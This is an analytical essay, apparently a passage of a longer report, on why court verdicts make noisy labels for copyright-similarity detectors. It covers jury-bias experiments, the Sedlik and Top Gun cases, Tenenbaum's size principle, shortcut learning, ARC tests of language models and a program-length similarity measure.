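Whatever the explanation, this pattern is a problem for anyone who trains a model on judicial opinions. Consider a program that checks only whether the opinion mentions a limit, and predicts a win for the defendant if it does and for the plaintiff if it doesn't. It would be right about 68 percent of the time (0.63 × 0.68 + 0.37 × 0.67) without any access to either work. Always predicting a win for the defendant would be right about 55 percent of the time. The 13-point gain would come from the judge's reasons, which don't exist yet when a new case arrives.

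### What changes a similarity rating

Experiments can show the same pair of works to many people, which courts don't do. In *Judging Similarity* (2014), Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan asked 152 people online to rate eight pairs of images from 1 (least similar) to 7 (most similar). They told one group that the second creator had copied the first work, and the other group that the second creator hadn't known about the first work. They instructed everyone to judge only by the works themselves.

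The group that knew about the copying gave an average rating of 4.61, against 4.28 in the other group (p = 0.009). The effect varied a lot between pairs of images. The average rating for one pair of rugs rose from 3.51 to 4.20, while the rating for a pair labelled "American Gothic" didn't change. Only two of the eight pairs, both rugs, showed a significant difference on their own, and without them the overall effect was marginal (p = 0.068). If the effect is real, it's a problem for copyright trials, where jurors normally hear the evidence of copying before they compare the works.

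In a second experiment, 493 people each rated one pair of photographs from 1 to 10. This time the instructions explained that the ratings concerned a copyright suit and that one photograph was a copy of the other. The average rating was 7.21 among people who read that the original photographer had spent two months on the shot, and 6.71 among those who read that it took ten minutes (p = 0.030). US copyright law gives no credit for effort, so this information should have made no difference. Telling people that the copy had cut sales of the original by more than 60 percent had no effect.

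The second result is a little weaker than it looks. After seeing the first results, the researchers dropped the sales question to put more people into the comparison of effort, and a p-value is weaker evidence when researchers adjust the sample partway through a study.

The shifts are also small, and participants in both experiments only rated similarity on a scale, without deciding whether it was "substantial". A juror's rating could easily rise from 6.7 to 7.2 without changing their vote.

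The spread within each group may be more informative than the shift between groups. Among people who read that the photograph took ten minutes, 26 percent rated the pair at 5 or below and 20 percent rated it at 9 or 10. They all had the same images and facts. If a rating of 6 or more counted as a vote for infringement, two people picked at random from that group would vote the same way only about 62 percent of the time (0.741² + 0.259²).

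That figure is rough, because two people with the same opinion may give different ratings, such as 5 and 7. Real jurors also hear far more evidence and deliberate before deciding. Deliberation should cancel some individual quirks, but it's less likely to cancel a bias that most jurors share, such as sympathy for a photographer who worked for two months.

The experiment most relevant to levels of abstraction is Jamie Lund's *An Empirical Examination of the Lay Listener Test in Music Composition Copyright Infringement* (2011), which tested whether listeners can compare two musical compositions while ignoring how the musicians perform them. According to the summary by Balganesh and colleagues, who call the study preliminary, the listeners couldn't. The legal test concerns the composition, but they compared the recordings, a more detailed level that includes the performance. This gives some experimental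 support to Sprigman and Hedrick's worry that jurors can't "un-hear" what they are supposed to leave out.

### A photograph and a tattoo

In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis against a black background, with his fingers to his lips as if to say "Shh!". Sedlik positioned the fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, adjusted Davis's hair, selected his clothes and designed the lighting. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, better known as Kat Von D, offered a free tattoo of Davis to a friend who played the trumpet, and he sent Sedlik's photograph to her assistant. She traced the photograph on a light box to make a stencil, transferred it to his arm and inked the tattoo over two sessions with the photograph hanging beside her. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

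Sedlik sued, and the case went to trial in January 2024. The jury decided that neither the finished tattoo nor the tracing was similar enough to the photograph to infringe, and it reached the same conclusion about four of her posts on social media. Another four posts showed the photograph itself in the background, so she had conceded that they were similar, but the jury accepted them as fair use.

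The verdict is easier to understand if the jurors were comparing fine details. Von Drachenberg testified that she had added shading and texture to the face and changed the waves in the hair to give a sense of movement. She had also left out the black background, part of the wrist and Sedlik's reflection in Davis's eyes. But a group of tattoo artists who filed a brief in the appeal attributed every difference to the change of medium. The two images match at the level of pose, expression, lighting and camera angle.

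The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* on 2 January 2026. The three judges held that the intrinsic test is for the jury to apply and that they wouldn't second-guess its impression. Two of them, Kim Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, wrote separately to criticize the test. Both thought that the tattoo infringed but that the circuit's precedents prevented them from ruling that way. Wardlaw proposed dropping the intrinsic test and concentrating on filtration. She argued that lay observers are especially likely to miss copying when the works are in different media.

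Johnstone argued that the test had lost its original meaning. The phrase "total concept and feel" entered the circuit's law in a 1970 case about greeting cards, where it referred to the way a card combined words and pictures that nobody could own separately. In 1977 the court built the intrinsic test around the phrase, in a dispute over whether the McDonald's character Mayor McCheese copied a children's television show. By 1990 judges were examining nearly all the concrete similarities under the extrinsic test, which left only the jury's subjective reaction for the intrinsic one. Johnstone objected that jurors are supposed to find facts, not report their feelings.

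He also found that appeals can correct only one of the two mistakes a jury can make. If a jury wrongly finds infringement because of unprotected elements, the appeals court can filter those elements out and overturn the verdict, but the plaintiff has no remedy if the jury wrongly finds no similarity. The Ninth Circuit has never reversed a jury's finding of no similarity under the intrinsic test. The final record therefore contains more of the mistakes that favor defendants, and a detector trained on those verdicts as labels would learn to be too lenient.

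Sedlik's lawyers asked for a rehearing in February, according to Glaser Weil's *Ninth Circuit Accepts En Banc Review in Sedlik Copyright Case*. On 9 June 2026 the court agreed to have a larger panel rehear the case and vacated the January ruling, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight*. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that the larger panel heard argument on 29 September. The panel had not ruled by early December.

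Law Disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?* describes one proposed replacement for the intrinsic test, in which judges would determine which elements of a work are protectable before the jury decides whether the defendant copied them. The Motion Picture Association, whose members both own copyrights and get sued over them, opposes dropping the test. Its brief to the larger panel, *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), argues that courts in the circuit have used the test successfully for decades and that litigants know it well.

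### Top Gun, decided the same day

On the day of the *Sedlik* ruling, three other Ninth Circuit judges decided a copyright case without a jury. In 1983 Ehud Yonay wrote a magazine article, "Top Guns", about the US Navy's school for fighter pilots. Paramount bought the rights and made the 1986 film *Top Gun*. In 2022 it released a sequel, *Top Gun: Maverick*, and the article's current owners, Shosh and Yuval Yonay, sued.

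In *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp* (Miller, 2026), the appeals court upheld the trial judge's ruling for the studio. According to IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz*, the court set aside stock scenes, high-level themes and facts about the real training program. *9th Circ. Affirms Paramount's Win In 'Top Gun' IP Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the court found the remaining similarities too abstract for copyright to protect.

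Both defendants won, but only Miller gave reasons that a reader can check. The *Sedlik* jury only filled in a verdict form, so when Sedlik asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, the judge had to infer the jury's reason. She inferred that the jurors thought Von Drachenberg had copied only unprotected elements, but they might just as well have thought that the tattoo felt different.

Even with filtration, another court might have decided *Yonay* differently. In July 2026 the Yonays asked the Supreme Court to take their case. The *Yonay Petition* (2026) argues that the appeals courts are "deeply divided" on the test, and that five of them, including the one in New York, compare works as wholes from an ordinary observer's perspective. If that's right, the label on a pair of works may depend on where the plaintiff sued.

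### What unreliable verdicts do to a detector's score

Suppose each verdict has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. Two verdicts on the same case agree if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree 68 percent of the time.

Suppose an engineer tests a detector against verdicts that are right 80 percent of the time, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time. The detector matches the verdict when both are right (0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01), so it scores 77 percent. The engineer would probably conclude that it needs more work, although it's much more reliable than the verdicts used to grade it. Even a perfect detector would score only 80 percent.

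| Detector | How often it is right | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Very good | 95% | 77% |
| Good | 90% | 74% |
| Imitates the jurors' mistakes | 74% | 90% |

The table shows two further problems. The gap between the "very good" and "good" detectors shrinks from five points to three, so the engineer needs more test cases to tell which is better. The more serious problem is in the last row, where the detector has learned to respond to whatever influences jurors, such as evidence of the author's effort. It agrees with the verdict 90 percent of the time whether the verdict is right or wrong, so it is right only 74 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), yet it scores 13 points higher on the test than the very good detector.

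The usual remedy is to have several people judge each case separately and use the majority answer. If three judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10 percent of the time. But if all three respond to the same irrelevant fact, they will agree on the wrong label, so high agreement between judges is not enough to show that the labels are good.

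The 0.2 is an assumption for the example. The ten-minute group in the photograph experiment would give about 0.26, if we count a rating of 6 or more as a vote for infringement and treat the majority as right. Neither number is a measured error rate for juries.

### Can a verdict be wrong?

A skeptic could object that this arithmetic makes no sense, because there is no fact about whether the tattoo is "substantially similar" apart from what the jury decides. Hand came close to this view when he called such decisions inevitably ad hoc. If he was right, two juries that disagree have made different choices, and neither has made an error.

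The objection is strongest for the intrinsic test, in which jurors give only their impression. But even that test is about how an ordinary reasonable person would respond, so an unusual jury could get it wrong. Other parts of the inquiry have firmer answers, such as whether a bass line was common before the plaintiff used it, which is a historical fact. Courts also treat some verdicts as mistakes, as the Ninth Circuit does when it overturns a finding of infringement that rests on unprotected elements.

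Even if the skeptic is right, the numbers still hold when "correct" means "what most juries would decide". If 80 out of 100 juries would find that the tattoo infringes, a detector that outputs "infringes" will match a randomly chosen jury 80 percent of the time, and no detector that sees only the two images can do better. Reporting "80 percent" would be more honest, and would leave the operator to decide what to do about conduct that one jury in five would allow.

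Jurors apparently take into account the two months that the photographer spent on the shot, so a detector meant to predict their verdicts should too. A detector meant to apply copyright law should ignore that time, and would therefore give different answers in some close cases. Training on verdicts produces the first kind of detector by default.

### Which disputes reach a verdict

The cases in the legal record are probably harder to decide than most disputes. If both sides can see who will win, they can settle and save the cost of a trial. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (George Priest and Benjamin Klein, 1984) uses this reasoning to predict that disputes that go to trial will cluster near the legal line, and that under certain conditions plaintiffs will win about half of them.

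Asay notes that the nearly even win rates he found fit this prediction. But they reveal very little about consistency, because perfectly consistent judges would produce an even split if they saw only close cases, and so would judges who decided at random.

Because close cases are more likely to reach court, the court record exaggerates how much people disagree about copying in general. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 complaints, 950 obvious and 50 close, and competent judges err on none of the obvious ones and 40 percent of the close ones. Their overall error rate is 2 percent. If only the close complaints lead to lawsuits, an engineer who builds a test from the verdicts will measure an error rate of 40 percent. A detector could therefore do badly on decided cases and still handle most of the platform's complaints correctly. It could also do well on close cases and fail on obvious ones,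 because the record contains few obvious cases.

Publication also skews the sample, because judges tend to publish opinions that change the law or attract public interest. Among the published opinions Asay studied from 2010 to 2019, plaintiffs won the main question only 35 percent of the time, but the two sides were much closer to even once he included unpublished ones. Judges rarely write opinions about jury verdicts, so only three of the 1,005 opinions in his sample come from jury trials.

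*Sedlik* doesn't fit the theory neatly, since two of the three appeals judges thought the similarity was overwhelming, and such a case ought to settle. Johnstone's concurrence suggests why it might not. Plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit can almost never win before trial, because the intrinsic test is for the jury. Even a plaintiff with a clear case has to pay for a trial and risk an unpredictable verdict, and a defendant who knows this has less reason to settle. An unreliable test can therefore add easy cases to the record with the wrong labels.

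### Models fitted to individual judges

Some of the disagreement between judges may be predictable. If one judge regularly protects plots and another rarely does, a model given the judge's identity could predict how each would rule. A detector trained without that information would have only contradictory labels to learn from.

The best-known evidence comes from the US Supreme Court and isn't about copyright. In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, Ruger, Kim, Martin and colleagues (2004) built a separate decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) for each of the nine justices. The trees used six general facts about a case, such as its subject area and the court it came from, and nothing about the quality of the legal arguments. They correctly predicted 75 percent of the outcomes in the term that began in October 2002, compared with 59 percent for a group of legal experts.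 The trees and the experts each correctly predicted about two in three of the individual justices' votes.

So some judges are consistent enough for a crude model to predict their votes. But a model can predict a justice's votes from the subject area and the lower court without learning anything about what the law requires. Similarly, the program that searched for mentions of copyright's limits could predict the winner without access to the works.

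Copyright judges would also be much harder to model this way, because each one decides so few cases. Asay's estimate implies roughly 3,000 opinions on substantial similarity in 42 years. The United States has more than 600 federal trial judgeships, so that is fewer than five opinions per judgeship, and fewer still per judge, because most judgeships changed hands during the period. A few judges in New York and Los Angeles may have written enough to reveal a pattern. For the rest, a model can't distinguish a judge's settled view of where ideas end and expression begins from the particular facts of two or three lawsuits.

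## Can decided cases teach a learner the right level?

Decided cases can narrow down the right level of abstraction, but they can't settle it alone. Any finite set of verdicts fits several levels, so a learner, whether a law student or a program, needs further assumptions to choose among them. Under one such assumption, three findings of infringement are enough to pick a level with near certainty, but that assumption probably doesn't hold for cases that reach court. A learner can learn more from findings of no infringement, if they concern the right works.

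### Why the same verdicts fit several levels

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in 1955 with an invented color word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. The same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims predict different colors for an emerald dug up in 2031.

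Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date in their definitions depends on which words you start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if observed before the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green". The observed emeralds fit both "green" and "grue", and Goodman's own solution was that people generalize with the words they have long used for generalizing.

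The competing readings of "do not copy this story" are all natural, unlike "grue". Suppose a court finds that the cheese-shop version of "Forty Grams" infringes. That rules out a norm that protects only the exact sentences. It fits a norm that protects the scenes, the outline or the theme, because the cheese-shop version shares all of those. Now suppose the court also rules against a bakery version and a butcher's version, both of which keep the bag of sugar, the hidden extras and the returned parcel. A learner who only checks which readings fit the verdicts gains nothing from the two new cases, because the same three readings still fit.

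### The size principle

People seem to learn how general a rule is from several examples. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum used a number game to explain how. He showed eight people one or four numbers that fit a hidden rule and asked how likely various other numbers were to fit it. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else, although "even numbers" fits those examples just as well.

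In Tenenbaum's model, the learner starts with a list of candidate rules, called hypotheses, and a prior probability for each. The learner multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing these examples if that hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The model assumes that the examples are random draws from the things the rule covers. If hypothesis *h* covers 50 things, each has a 1 in 50 chance of coming up on any draw, so for *n* examples:

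likelihood of the examples under *h* = (1 / size of *h*)ⁿ

The likelihood is zero if any example falls outside *h*. Among hypotheses that contain all the examples, smaller ones give them a higher likelihood, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and seven powers of two (counting 1). Four powers of two above 1 are about 2,600 times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", since (50/7)⁴ ≈ 2,600.

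The same calculation applies to "Forty Grams". Suppose 10 works share its detailed scenes, 100 share its outline (including those 10) and 1,000 share its theme (including those 100). The learner gives the three readings equal priors and then sees infringing works that all share the scenes.

| Infringing works seen | Norm covers scenes | Norm covers outline | Norm covers theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
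| 1 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

After three works the likelihoods are (1/10)³, (1/100)³ and (1/1,000)³, so the narrowest reading gets almost all the probability. If the norm covered the theme, three random draws from the 1,000 forbidden works would all share the scenes only one time in a million.

Tenenbaum also tested the model on a problem very close to choosing a level of abstraction. People learned an invented word such as "blicket" from three pictures of dalmatians, of different kinds of dog, or of different animals. They then picked out other blickets from 24 objects. They mostly chose the narrowest category that fit the pictures, as the size principle predicts. The model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in their choices, against 83 percent for a version that only checks whether a hypothesis fits the examples. *Evidence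 for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) later found support for the principle in a wide range of other data.

This doesn't solve Goodman's problem, because the learner can only choose from the hypotheses on the list. Tenenbaum's list for the number game had 5,083 entries, and he left out oddities like "all powers of two except 32". Someone also had to write the three entries on the list for "Forty Grams".

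### Who chose the examples?

The 99.9 percent figure depends on the infringing works being random draws from everything the norm forbids, which psychologists call strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks the works independently of the norm, and a judge then labels them. The size of a hypothesis no longer matters, because all three readings predict the same label, "infringing", for a work that shares the scenes. The probability of each reading therefore stays at one third, however many such works the learner sees.

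People are somewhat sensitive to this difference. In a 2007 experiment by Fei Xu and Tenenbaum, participants saw three examples of a new word, all from the same narrow subcategory. For one group, a teacher who knew the word chose all three. The other group saw one example, picked two more themselves and were told that both picks were right. The first group settled on a narrower meaning.

The original effect was very large (a standardized difference of 1.49) but came from only 14 adults. *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) reports five repetitions of the experiment, two of which found a statistically significant effect. Pooling these with the original results from adults and children gave a difference of 0.53, which psychologists usually call medium. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) likewise found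 that people follow the size principle more often when they know sampling is strong, but not consistently.

Litigated cases look much more like weak sampling. A copyright owner picks a target and the court labels it, so the cases are not a random draw from the set of infringing works. The closest laboratory match is an experiment by Hsu and Griffiths, described in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026). Adults learning a language judged a combination of words they had never encountered. They were less inclined to rule it out if they had learned by classifying items and getting feedback than if they had learned from sentences presented as a speaker's own.

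Pure weak sampling isn't quite right either, because owners have the norm in mind when they choose whom to sue. If nobody has ever sued over a copied outline, the reason may be that every lawyer knows outlines are free to copy, which would make the lack of suits good evidence for the narrow reading. But it is much weaker evidence if outline copying is harder to notice, or if such disputes settle before trial. A learner would need to know why disputes reach court, which the verdicts don't record. If it assumed the cases were random draws, it could become 99.9 percent sure of the narrow reading from three suits that owners brought only because they were easy to win.

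### What an acquittal rules out

A finding of no infringement can settle which level the norm protects, without any assumption about how cases are sampled. Suppose the court clears the pharmacist film, which shares the outline of "Forty Grams" but not its scenes. A norm protecting outlines or themes would have prohibited the film, so the probability of both those readings falls to zero. Only the scenes reading remains, even for a learner who had given each of the three a probability of one third.

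A cleared work helps the learner only if it shares the theme, outline or scenes of the original. If the court clears a film that shares only the theme, the learner can drop the theme reading but still can't choose between scenes and outline. Clearing a cookbook that shares none of these doesn't rule out any reading. *Nichols* was useful because Universal won even though its film shared an outline with the play, so the learner can drop the outline reading.

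Real acquittals are less decisive than this. If each verdict has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, clearing the pharmacist film raises the probability of the scenes reading only from 33 to 67 percent (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)). It would take four independent acquittals of that kind to pass 99 percent. A defendant may also win because he had a license or had never seen the original. The written opinion gives the reason, but a learner given only the label "no violation" could mistake a ruling about a license for one about outlines.

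Few stories lead to even one lawsuit, let alone several, so a learner has to pool verdicts about different works. It must assume that outlines of different novels are about equally general and get the same treatment. Hand doubted that decisions carry over from one work to another. They didn't carry over from novels to news articles in Judge Stein's rulings on ChatGPT, which treated summaries of the two differently.

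### Shortcuts and underspecification

The same problem can arise in neural networks, and an engineer may not notice it. Suppose the three-feature detector for copies of "Forty Grams", with its threshold of 0.5, is trained on retellings like the cheese-shop version, labelled "violation", and unrelated works, labelled "no violation". A typical unrelated work might measure 0 on words, 0 on scenes and 0.1 on summaries.

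A detector with all its weight on scenes gets every one of these cases right, and so does one with all its weight on summaries. They would also get the same score on any test set of similar cases, but the first clears the pharmacist film and the second flags it.

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Several models fit the data and do equally well on the usual tests, but they behave differently on new kinds of input. Something incidental, such as the random numbers that training started from, then determines which model training produces.

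A related problem is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify them by position alone.

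At least three rules fit the original pictures: sorting by shape, by position or, because the moons were smaller, by the number of white pixels. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, no test on similar pictures can distinguish these rules, and nothing in the training data identifies the intended one. A copyright detector could similarly learn to look for names if every infringing work in its training set happened to keep the original characters' names.

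### Do newer models find the intended abstraction?

Unlike the stars-and-moons network, which learned only from its training pictures, large language models are trained on a great deal of text about stories, rules and categories, so they might be much better at guessing which level people have in mind. Researchers have tested this mostly with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are very different from novels, but their designer had a definite rule in mind for each one, so researchers can check whether a model found that rule or another one that also fits the examples.

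In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked three models to produce the grid and state the rule for 480 simple tasks built around concepts such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3, reading the grids as numbers, solved about 76 percent when it could also run code, compared with 73 percent for people. But about 27 percent of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7 percent for people.

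The designers of one puzzle intended a rule about position, which was to output the color in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead worked at the level of the numbers that stood for the colors. It proposed finding the least frequent values, sorting them in ascending order and returning the second smallest. This gave the right grid because the numbers happened to fall in a suitable order.

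The comparison with people isn't perfect. The human participants saw pictures while the models read numbers, and for about 19 percent of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. All three models are also old.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The test was based on the idea that someone who has grasped a rule can use it in several ways. For each puzzle, the models had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a new example, repair a broken one and work backward from an output to an input. They solved 63 to 89 percent of the standard puzzles but passed all five exercises on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 percent.

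Some of that drop comes from the scoring rule, under which failing one exercise out of five counts as failing the puzzle. The researchers also ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort, and stronger models have come out since. Two of the detailed results matter more for detectors than the headline numbers do.

The first concerns the exercise in which models judged whether a pair of grids followed the rule, as a detector would. On the new puzzles, the models wrongly accepted 47 to 71 percent of the errors that people had made or designed, but at most 23 percent of those created by tampering with the correct program. People's mistakes often come from applying a slightly different rule, so they resemble the close cases that courts see.

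The second result concerns cases where a model wrote a correct program for the rule but got another exercise wrong. On the standard puzzles, only 21 percent of those wrong answers agreed with the model's own program. So in most cases the model had stated the right rule and then failed to follow it, rather than faithfully applying a different one. This is worrying for anyone who trusts an LLM judge because it can explain the norm correctly.

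*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested models with downloadable weights on 1,600 newly generated puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. An engineer who checked one grid per puzzle would badly overestimate how often the model had learned the rule.

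Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller model from scratch on the puzzles' own examples. It fully solved 2 percent of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle and 58 percent when trained on 24. The second score was higher than that of any of the large models, which had seen only three examples per puzzle. This is encouraging for detectors because it suggests that a model can often learn a rule from enough varied examples. But a program generated those examples from a known rule and labelled them without error, and courts can't produce decided cases that way.

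The researchers then found that Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations grouped puzzles by the operation involved, such as recoloring or moving an object, more strongly than by the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside". The model had formed an abstraction that covers many different puzzles, though not mainly the one the benchmark was built around. The study doesn't establish that the model relies on this grouping when it solves a puzzle.

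Other researchers have tried Tenenbaum's number game on language models, though only on older ones. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's o1-mini relied on mathematical rules and rarely generalized from a single number, which people do readily. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, found little sign of the size principle in five models when they only asked the models whether a number belonged. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, such as "even" or "a power of 2", GPT-4o's answers came close to people's. An LLM judge might similarly benefit from a prompt that describes a story's scenes, outline and theme before asking for a ruling.

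### Paired cases and their limit

The main remedy for shortcuts and underspecification is to train and test on pairs of cases that differ at only one level. For "Forty Grams", an engineer could take the cheese-shop version and write a second story with the same outline but entirely new scenes. If the first is labeled "violation" and the second "no violation", the scenes must explain the different labels. Another pair could keep the scenes, change only the names, and label both versions "violation", which would teach the detector to ignore names.

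A single pair can narrow the options considerably. Suppose the three-feature detector divides all its weight between scenes and summaries, with none on words. If it has to fit only the retellings and the unrelated works, the weight on summaries could be anything from 0 to 1. Once the engineer adds the pharmacist film as "no violation", that weight can be at most 0.5, because a higher weight would put the film's score above the threshold.

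Courts rarely supply such pairs, since two defendants seldom copy the same work at clearly different levels. Engineers therefore have to write them, and their stories may differ in ways nobody planned. If one writer produced all the lawful versions, the detector might learn to recognize that writer's style. Pairs also cover only the differences somebody thought to vary, so a set that never changes the narrator's voice can't show whether the detector depends on it.

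The deeper limit is that the engineer has to know the right level before labelling the pair. Labelling the pharmacist film lawful already gives the answer that the detector was supposed to learn. Training on a pair can therefore only teach a detector a decision about the level that someone has already made.

Even in designed puzzles, the examples can fit both a narrow rule and a broader one. Two programmers separately wrote software to produce extra examples for the original ARC puzzles. One puzzle shows grids of three rows and three columns, where the position of a gray cell determines the color of its row. One programmer kept to three columns, while the other allowed wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both versions fit every example in the puzzle.

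Beger and colleagues chose the narrower reading for their benchmark because a solver would have little reason to guess the wider one. When they checked the models' programs against the wider versions of the puzzles, accuracy fell to roughly 3 percent. They note that a pair they labelled invalid may still follow some other rule that fits the examples, so their labels are correct only for the rule they picked. They could write that rule as a program, but for "Forty Grams", someone would have to decide without such a program whether the pharmacist film is lawful.

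## How well do programs judge whether expression was copied?

Programs can estimate how similar two works are, and some of their estimates agree with people's ratings or with court outcomes more often than chance would explain. But none of the main published tests shows that a program can set aside the unprotected similarities before weighing the rest, which is the step copyright depends on most. Researchers have tried a mathematical formula, a melody-matching program, a panel of models that read images, and an LLM judge with ten separate questionnaires. In each case, either people had chosen the level of abstraction in advance or the test couldn't show whether the program had chosen well.

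### Measuring a copy by the length of a program

*Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) proposes a formula for substantial similarity that measures how much easier it is to produce the new work with the original at hand than without it.

The plaintiff writes the shortest computer program she can that reads the original and prints the defendant's work. The defendant writes the shortest program he can that prints the same work without reading the protected parts of the original. If the original is no help, the two programs will be about equally long. If the defendant simply copied, the plaintiff's program needs only an instruction to repeat its input, while the defendant's has to contain the whole work. Writing *x* for the original and *y* for the new work:

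similarity = C(*y* given *b*) − C(*y* given *b* and *x*)

C is the minimum, over all programs that print *y*, of the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. Including the running time stops either side from winning by brute force. A very short program could try every possible text of *n* bits until it found the right one, but it would run for about 2ⁿ steps, which adds *n* bits to the total.

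The letter *b* stands for the background, which both programs may use without penalty. It contains the unprotected parts of each work, along with any other relevant works the two sides agree on.

No method can always find the shortest possible program, so a court would compare the programs the parties submit. Each side has a reason to make its own program short, and a judge can check both programs by running them. Counting the edits that turn one text into the other would be simpler, but it would miss a translation or a reshuffled copy.

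In a 1971 case, for example, Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry, which sold a bee-shaped pin set with 19 white jewels, sued the Kalpakians, whose own jeweled bees came in three sizes with nine to thirty jewels. Scheffler and colleagues describe each pin as a list of jewels with their kind, size, position and color, and put the size and shape of the bees in the background. The defendants' program has to spell out the whole pattern on their pins. The plaintiff's program can copy from Rosenthal's pin wherever the patterns overlap, so it is shorter by the length of the overlap. Scheffler and colleagues take that length to be close to zero because the court had described the overlap as small.

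Even an identical pattern would have produced a low number, because once the bee's shape is part of the background, a short program can fill its back with rows of jewels, and having Rosenthal's pin to copy from makes that program only slightly shorter. This is attractive because it reproduces the merger principle without a special rule, but it depends on having put the bee's shape in the background. If the court had treated the shape as Rosenthal's expression, the defendants' program would have had to draw a bee from scratch, and the number would have been higher.

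"Forty Grams" illustrates this dependence. Scheffler and colleagues cite an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that an English word carries about 12 bits. At that rate, a 250-word list of the story's scenes takes 3,000 bits and a 25-word outline takes 300. Suppose both sides may use the same language model, without counting its size, to turn scenes into prose and prose into scenes. Access to the original then saves the plaintiff the bits needed to describe whatever the two works share that isn't already in the background.

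| What the court puts in the background | Similarity of the cheese-shop version | Similarity of the pharmacist film |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | 3,300 bits | 300 bits |
| Theme and outline | 3,000 bits | 0 |
| Theme, outline and scenes | 0 | 0 |

By choosing the background, the court chooses a level of abstraction, and that choice changes the cheese-shop version's measurement from 3,300 bits to zero. The court also has to decide how many bits are too many. A single cutoff would fit the law badly because, as *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) explains, works made up mostly of facts, functional elements or conventions get only "thin" protection.

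Long works cause another problem. If the cheese-shop story has 5,000 words of new prose, each program needs about 60,000 bits to reproduce them, and if the plaintiff's program is 6 percent longer than necessary, the excess erases the entire difference in length between the two programs. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is unstable when both programs are long. They propose that the plaintiff concede everything she isn't suing over, which then becomes background that doesn't count toward either program's length.

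They check the formula against six decided disputes, including *Baker v. Selden* and *Altai*, and find that it agrees with the courts in all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they argue the cases on paper without running any programs. The defendants also won all six, so a formula that always gave zero would have agreed just as often. The main inputs come from the courts' own rulings. For *Baker*, they put the bookkeeping method in the background, even though the Supreme Court had to decide whether Selden's copyright covered that method.

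Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge this, leaving filtration to the courts and offering the formula only to help with the comparison that follows. Some later theorists also leave the problem to others. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), which defines copyright protection for generative models mathematically, treats "substantial similarity" and "ideas" as functions that someone else will supply, and calls precise definitions of them "perhaps impossible".

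### Forty music disputes

Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) tested estimates of infringement against real outcomes in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*. They collected disputes from 1915 to 2018 for which they could find recordings of both works. Thirty were American and the rest came from six other jurisdictions. The defendant won 22 and lost 18, though one of the losses was a settlement in which a Japanese publisher admitted copying, not strictly a court decision.

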